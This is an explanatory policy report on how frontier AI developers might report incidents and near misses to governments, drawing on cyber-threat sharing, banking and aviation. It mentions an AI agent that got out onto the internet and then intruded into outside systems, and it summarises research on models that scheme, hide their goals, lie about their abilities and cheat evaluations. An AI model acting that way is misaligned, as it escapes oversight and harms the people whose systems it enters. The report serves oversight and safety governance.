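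Both companies told the committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents. The Australian government is considering it and has set up a taskforce to examine whether its own procedures can handle such incidents. The taskforce's findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027. A law could set a deadline for reports and specify who receives them, the two things that went wrong after 12 August, but it could not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done.

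## Should developers report broadly, or only what can be acted on?

In May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed an agent on the internet, where it should not have been. In hindsight, this was a warning of the July attack on Hugging Face, but most odd events at a developer probably lead to nothing. If OpenAI had reported every such event to a government office, this one might have gone unread, but the company would probably have left it out if it had reported only events that an official could obviously act on.

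### The case for narrow categories

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) limits its members' exchange to three kinds of serious risk because it thinks companies will keep contributing only if what they receive is useful. It treats information as noise if it lacks context, priority or clear relevance to a decision the recipient has to make. An engineer who receives ten such messages a week will soon start skimming them, and may then miss a warning about a jailbreak that works on her own company's model.

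Formal reports to governments raise the same problem. If the definition of a reportable event is too broad, officials get so many reports that they struggle to find the serious ones. If it is vague, each company interprets it differently. Officials then couldn't tell whether a company that files forty reports is more dangerous than one that files four, or just more careful.

Kolt and colleagues favour wide reporting, but they accept that requiring developers to disclose safety test results could deter some from testing rigorously. They also warn that recipients could misuse sensitive information or lose it to attackers, a risk that grows with every report on a dangerous capability.

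The FMF wants companies to share some weak signals, such as near misses, through voluntary channels. It warns that vague arrangements can also lead to too little sharing, because nobody has the job of receiving a particular kind of information. It therefore disagrees with supporters of broad reporting mainly about who chooses which weak signals to pass on, a choice the FMF's approach mostly leaves to the company that holds them.

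### The case for breadth

Serious failures often begin with small ones. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to identify hazards, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The law rarely requires such reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the instruments it collected.

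Some dangers also become visible only when someone combines reports from several companies. Suppose five developers each see one customer ask the same unusual series of chemistry questions. Each company escalates only after three attempts, so none of them does. An agency that received all five reports would notice the pattern. Financial regulators already deal with this problem. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, related incidents that share a root cause can count together towards the reporting threshold, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

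The developer may also be a poor judge of what others can act on. A company might see nothing useful in a failed attempt to get into its systems, while an intelligence agency might recognise the attacker. In the nuclear work described earlier, only the government could tell whether some of the answers were dangerous. A developer that decides alone also has a reason to withhold a report that could delay a launch. The study of twenty jurisdictions cites the term "detection asymmetry" for this arrangement in EU law, where developers both see the safety problems and choose whether to escalate them.

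*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) supports broad reporting. It recommends extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, and suggests offering companies liability protection or credit with regulators if they disclose near misses.

Developers that use automated monitoring would still need judgement about what to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that monitors can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a burden. So a company that reported only what its software flagged could miss many real problems and still send officials too many false alarms.

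### A worked example

Suppose frontier developers notice 1,000 unusual events in a year, 10 of them serious. Under a narrow rule, they report 27 events, including 7 of the serious ones. Under a broad rule, they report 610, including all 10. The agency receiving the reports has enough staff to examine 100 of them properly.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 27 | 610 |
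| Serious events among them | 7 | 10 |
| Reports the agency examines | 27 | 100 |
| Serious events it examines, if it takes reports in random order | 7 | About 1.6 |

The last figure is 100 × 10/610. Under the broad rule, developers report every serious event, but the agency never gets to most of them. It gets to less than a quarter as many as it would under the narrow rule, despite having more information.

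More staff could reverse the result. If the agency can examine *c* of the 610 broad reports in random order, it will reach an average of *c* × 10/610 serious events. That exceeds the narrow rule's 7 once *c* passes 427, or 70% of the reports. The threshold is 70% because the narrow rule catches 70% of the serious events, and the agency has to examine the same share of the broad reports to match it.

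The broad rule would also be better, with no extra staff, if the agency could rank the reports well enough to put at least 8 serious events in the first 100. Random order would put 1.6 there on average, so the ranking has to work about five times better than chance. That is demanding but may be achievable, since even a rough rule, such as starting with reports that involve an outside victim, might provide much of the improvement.

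The agency could also combine the two rules by first examining the 27 reports that meet the narrow definition, which contain 7 serious events, and then examining 73 of the other 583, chosen at random. The random sample would turn up another 0.4 serious events on average. This is a small gain, but under the narrow rule alone the agency would not examine those 73 reports.

A quick first reading makes the combination more attractive. If skimming a report takes a tenth of the effort of examining it, the agency could examine the 27, skim the other 583 and still have time to examine 14 of those it skimmed. The combination would beat the narrow rule if those 14 included at least one of the three serious events that the narrow rule missed.

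The example leaves out two important effects. First, broad reporting can reveal patterns across events, like the five chemistry customers, but the example treats every event separately. Second, the rule could change developers' behaviour. If a broad duty made them test less, they would discover fewer than 10 serious events, and sorting the reports better would not reveal the rest.

A handful of frontier developers filing 610 reports a year would produce about 12 a week, which a small team could read. Examining 100 of them properly would be harder. CAISI averaged about two model evaluations a month up to May 2026, though looking into one event should usually take less work than testing a model. The volume also depends heavily on what counts as an event. Anthropic's July review of its hacking tests alone covered more than 141,000 runs, and no agency could keep up if every alert from such tests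 became a report.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has tried sharing cyber threat information at high volume. In 2016 CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service created to carry out the 2015 Act. A participant's computer sends CISA a technical clue, such as the address of a malicious website. CISA removes irrelevant personal details and distributes the clue to other participants, whose security systems can read it automatically.

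The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), an internal watchdog, has reviewed the programme repeatedly. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The first column of numbers includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
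| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

DHS's information-sharing programme grew quickly at first, but reviewers doubted from the start that sharing more information made anyone safer. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS OIG, 2020) cites a 2017 finding that the department had emphasised speed and volume, while its system failed to provide the quality and context defenders needed. By 2020 the programme had more participants and indicators but had made little progress on quality.

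Eight participating organisations interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) generally said that most indicators lacked enough context to act on. A security team might receive an address without learning why it was suspicious or whether it was still in use. Some indicators were false alarms, and a few pointed to addresses already known to be harmless. Large agencies could filter these out, but some others lacked the staff or tools.

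CISA had too few staff to improve the programme. It had dropped a dashboard for producing reports in 2018 because of staff shortages, and two contractor posts supporting the programme ended in August 2021. The programme treated the number of indicators as its main achievement but could not measure it reliably. Officials claimed that the number had risen by 162% in a year, but the reviewers could not confirm this.

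In March 2022 CISA introduced a new version with more room for context and a score showing whether other sources supported an indicator. The score was a form of ranking, which the worked example suggests should help a great deal. But the number of participants kept falling, from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023.

Noise may have driven participants away, which would fit the FMF's argument, but the reviews point to other causes as well. According to The Washington Times (2024), volume fell after 2020 mostly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns about moving data into AIS. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied data, The Record reports. The participants who answered the reviewers' questions in 2025 called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached replied, and satisfied users may have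 been more willing to respond.

AIS is therefore good evidence that a large volume of unexplained data helps little, but weaker evidence that broad reporting makes participants leave. Its indicators were very different from a frontier developer's reports. A machine can send a million addresses without anyone thinking about them, but a person would have to write an account of an agent's strange behaviour and would normally explain why it seemed strange. AIS also distributed its indicators widely, while a developer could send its account to a few analysts who know the subject.

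A cybersecurity company that joined AIS in March 2024 supplied 89% of that year's items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. A channel that depends this much on one contributor can suddenly lose most of its information if that contributor leaves. A channel for frontier developers would always have this weakness, because there are so few of them. Officials would have to design it so that every large developer wanted to stay.

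### Suspicious activity reports

A broad reporting duty with heavy penalties can produce a very large number of reports. US banks, for example, must report to FinCEN, part of the Treasury, any transactions that may involve money laundering or other crimes. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

The economist Előd Takáts explained how fines for failing to report can make reports less useful in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but it loses little by reporting an innocent one. The government can't investigate everything, so it relies on the bank's judgement about which transactions are suspicious. As fines rise, the bank reports more and more doubtful cases to protect itself, and the government learns less from each report.

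A simplified version shows the mechanism. If *q* is the probability that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine for missing it and *c* the cost of filing a report, the bank will report whenever

*q* × *F* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*F*.

If a report costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. With a fine of $1 million, it reports anything above 0.01%. If the fine keeps rising, the bank eventually reports almost everything, and officials learn no more than they would from a list of all its transactions. Takáts judged the US evidence consistent with his model and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

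The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led law enforcement to contact the bank. The banks want lighter reporting requirements, and the figure probably understates the reports' value because investigators can search the database without contacting a bank. But it suggests that most reports receive little individual attention.

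Frontier AI is unlikely to generate millions of written reports, so over-reporting won't reach the scale it has in banking, but developers could face the same incentive to over-report. If the duty to report covered near misses, the threat of a large EU fine would give a developer's lawyers good reason to report anything that might later look serious. A company could even hide an embarrassing finding among hundreds of trivial ones and later say that it had disclosed it.

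Reporting habits are easier to control when only a few companies report. FinCEN can't discuss them with every bank, but an official could call each of six developers and ask why last month's reports were so thin or so numerous. Developers also have a reason to keep the trust of the agency that receives their reports, because they will need its help again. Even so, penalties for failing to report should cover only a short list of clearly defined events. If they also covered weak signals, developers would file reports to protect themselves instead of thinking about what was worth reporting.

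### Near misses in aviation

Broad reporting has worked well in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential US system for reporting mistakes and near misses. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and people don't have to decide whether an event is serious before they report it.

The system can handle the reports because people with aviation experience sort them. At least two analysts read each one, looking first for hazards that need immediate attention. If they find one, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They combine reports of the same event and analyse a selection in more depth. They add the anonymised reports to a database that researchers can search, and pilots can read a monthly newsletter about what others have learned.

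This is close to the combined approach in the worked example. A broad range of reports is accepted, each gets a quick first reading, and only some get a full analysis. People who report promptly are also protected, which gives them a reason to be frank, whereas banks report mainly to avoid a penalty.

International aviation rules similarly require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. An international framework for banks also treats near misses as useful data for managing operational risk, such as the risk of failed systems.

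Aviation's example supports broad reporting for frontier AI, but the comparison is imperfect. Thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft, so a design flaw soon shows up in many reports. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so fewer reports will describe the same problem. Their models and test environments are still similar enough that one company can take warning from another's near miss, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

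An AI reporting system would have more trouble than NASA finding experts to read its reports. NASA can hire retired pilots and controllers who know what a normal flight looks like, but few people outside the developers know how an agent normally behaves during training. Even METR's narrow review of the Hugging Face case took three investigators. An AI reporting system would therefore have to recruit experienced staff from a small and very well-paid group. Without them, it would be more like AIS than NASA's system.

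### Sending different facts to different people

A developer's report contains several kinds of information, and not every recipient needs all of them. Kolt and colleagues divide the information into three groups. Only governments would receive the first, which covers how companies build and use their models, such as training methods and plans for new training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive the other two, which cover risks and harms, including near misses, and the measures taken against them.

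An incident report to other developers would describe what the user did and what went wrong, but leave out the model's design and training data. This protects commercial secrets while letting competitors learn from one another's mistakes. The company's name could also be left out, though governments would normally receive it if they could keep it secure.

The paper adds a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information can receive it from the others. This addresses free-riding, which discourages sharing. The FMF could adopt such a rule more easily than a federal agency, which the 2015 Act bars from doing so for cyber threat information. The paper also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith.

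This approach is clearly better than sending everything to everyone, but it still gives some recipients more than they need. Under its biosecurity examples, evidence that a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen would go to every participating developer and to outside experts. A competitor mainly needs to know how testers got the model to answer, so that it can run the same test, and doesn't need the answer itself. What each recipient gets should depend on what it would do with the information, which applies the FMF's argument for actionability to each fact separately.

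### Reporting before a capability becomes dangerous

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, gave governments a possible basis for getting information earlier. The companies promised that, "as appropriate", they would give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details they could not publish. Two papers propose more specific versions of that promise.

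Pistillo and Stix (2024) argued in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that existing arrangements delivered information too late. They noted that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 but did not publish the safety report until August. Even developers that had promised to notify a government about dangerous capabilities had not said exactly when they would do so.

Two researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose breaking each dangerous capability into the simpler skills that a model needs first. In their analogy, a thief must be able to hold tools before he can pick locks, and pick locks before he can rob a bank vault. Nuclear engineers use similar chains of events to work out how an accident could develop. Developers would agree on the steps, place them in zones that lead towards a "red line", and tell a government testing body as soon as a model reached a new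 step.

The paper's example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and people's power to affect it. Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. It can then pursue goals secretly and lie about its abilities in tests. Near the red line, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

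Security would rise with each zone. An early finding might need only ordinary confidentiality, while one close to the red line could be classified. Officials could help people without access by borrowing the intelligence agencies' "tearline", the part of a secret report that gives the substance without revealing sources or methods. They could then advise a hospital to install urgent patches within hours, without showing it the test that prompted the advice.

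The idea replaces a vague request for early warnings with a list of things to look for. Officials can also rank the reports they receive, putting a model that has just entered a late zone ahead of one that has moved between early zones. Companies also have less room to decide for themselves that a finding is unimportant.

But the zones would need regular revision. One of the first steps towards scheming is the ability to achieve goals, which any useful AI agent has. If developers had to notify officials at this step, they would now have to do so for every frontier model, and officials would learn nothing from the notices. Models may also acquire skills in a different order than researchers expect, so a model that lacks an early skill could still have a later one.

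As a model approaches the red line for scheming, it gets better at hiding its abilities, so the tests that should trigger a report become less reliable as the report becomes more important. This strengthens the case for reporting early, while the model is still bad at deceiving its testers and officials can trust the results most.

Pistillo and Stix wanted government AI safety institutes to receive the reports partly because most of the institutes were not regulators, a reason that looks weaker in the United States since the suspension of Claude Fable 5. They recognised that fear of enforcement could stop companies from sharing, and pointed to several existing remedies. For instance, EU law protects banks that report suspected money laundering in good faith, and the first member of a cartel to give investigators enough evidence can escape a fine. A similar advantage for the first developer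 to report a weakness shared across the industry would give companies a reason to report without waiting for one another.

#### Notice before training

Governments could hear about a model before it has any capabilities at all. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that a company could disclose before a large training run:

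- when it expects training to begin and end;
- how much computing power it will use;
- what data it will train on, including any biological sequence data;
- what capabilities and risks it expects;
- how it will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how it gets its energy;
- how it will protect the model and the site;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

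Developers could publish some of this information and give the rest only to their home government. For example, a company might announce that its security met its own commitments, but give only officials the details that an attacker would want.

Officials could also check whether the length of the run, the computing power, the amount of data and the expected capability roughly match, because larger training runs generally produce more capable models. If a company planned an enormous run but predicted only a slight improvement, officials would have good reason to ask why. A forecast could still be wrong even if it matched the other items.

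Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have all this information, and preparing the documents would cost a tiny fraction of what they spend on training. This is convincing about the paperwork, but companies would still worry about leaks, particularly of release dates and training data, and government staff would have to read the notices.

However, there would be few notices. If six developers each started five large runs a year, officials would receive 30. The notices would cover a wide range of subjects without creating the flood that AIS did. They would also give government testers time to plan, which matters because early access under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days.

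Breadth and actionability conflict less when early reports make later, more urgent ones easier to act on. A training notice rarely calls for an immediate response, so a strict test of actionability would exclude it. But an agency can use it to plan which specialists it will need and when.

### How to design the channel

The evidence favours broad reporting with strict sorting. A single rule for all reports would either miss early warnings or bury urgent ones, so developers should send information in tiers. The table shows one way to do this, combining the proposals above with lessons from aviation and AIS.

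| Tier | What belongs in it | When to send it | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An intrusion into someone else's system; a capability that could cause large-scale harm in a model close to release | Within a day for an intrusion, or a few days for a test result | The victim, if there is one, and a named government contact |
| Early warning | Near misses; a model's move into a new capability zone | Within two weeks | A small team that compares reports from all developers |
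| Background | Plans for training and testing; counts of less serious events | Before each large run, and every three months | The government testing body |

Penalties would apply only to the urgent tier. Reports in the early-warning tier would have legal protection, and developers would not be fined for honest mistakes about what to include, so they would have no reason to over-report as banks do. OpenAI's sighting of an agent on the internet in May would belong in this tier. A rule could list a few events that always qualify, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, even if the staff on duty don't think they matter.

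Developers would first assign each report a tier, but the receiving team could move it up. Employees should also be able to submit reports directly. These checks would limit a company's power to classify its own problems as minor.

#### Named recipients

Every kind of report needs a specific office to receive it, with a deputy and an emergency number. OpenAI's email about the Australian Medicare portal took nine days to reach senior officials partly because it went to a public inbox. In the United States, the voluntary practices of October 2026 already suggest reporting near misses involving agents to CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre. Software flaws should continue to go to the people who can repair them, with Gold Eagle ranking the flaws that need national coordination. Other recipients would get only the part of a report they could use.

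#### Standard templates

Different forms make reports hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template concentrates on identifying the product, while the OECD's framework asks more about how people were using it. The Commission also asks for a likely cause at first and leaves firm conclusions for a later report, whereas the OECD asks for a detailed classification of causes from the beginning.

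For early warnings, the Commission's approach is better. A developer that has to explain an event fully will wait until it understands what happened, as OpenAI did in August. On a short first form, the developer could report what happened, whether anyone outside the company was affected, what it thinks the recipient should do, and how sure it is. It could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. It should also report whether the same thing has happened before, because a recurring problem may matter more than any single case.

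A good form can keep an important fact from being missed. If the Medicare email had been a form with a box near the top to mark whether a model had entered the system, Services Australia would have seen immediately that it was more than a routine bug report.

#### Feedback to the sender

People put more care into reports when they know someone reads them. In DHS OIG's 2022 review of AIS, one federal agency complained that CISA had not promptly confirmed whether its indicators were adequate or what effect they might have. Banks have long made similar complaints about suspicious activity reports. The aviation newsletter, by contrast, regularly shows pilots what their reports have revealed.

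With so few developers, an AI team could answer every report individually. It might say that two other companies had seen the same behaviour, that the event looked harmless, or that the report needed more detail. The developer could use the answer to improve its next report and its monitoring. UK AISI and OpenAI had this kind of exchange at their weekly meetings in 2025, though they discussed flaws rather than near misses.

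#### Regular review of the thresholds

Any rule about what to report will become outdated as models improve. The agency can check its rule by examining a random sample of the reports it set aside, but this works poorly when serious events are rare, because the sample will often miss them. In the worked example, 583 reports fall outside the narrow definition and 3 of them are serious. A sample of 58 would contain none of the three about 73% of the time, so in most years the agency would wrongly conclude that its rule missed no serious reports.

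Officials and the developer would learn more by starting with serious incidents and working backwards. For each one, they would find the earliest record of the problem and ask whether the reporting rule would have brought it to anyone's attention. In the Hugging Face case, that record would probably be OpenAI's sighting in May. If the rule would have left that sighting unreported, they should change the rule. They should also remove triggers that have produced many reports and no useful findings, because reading those reports takes time away from later warnings.
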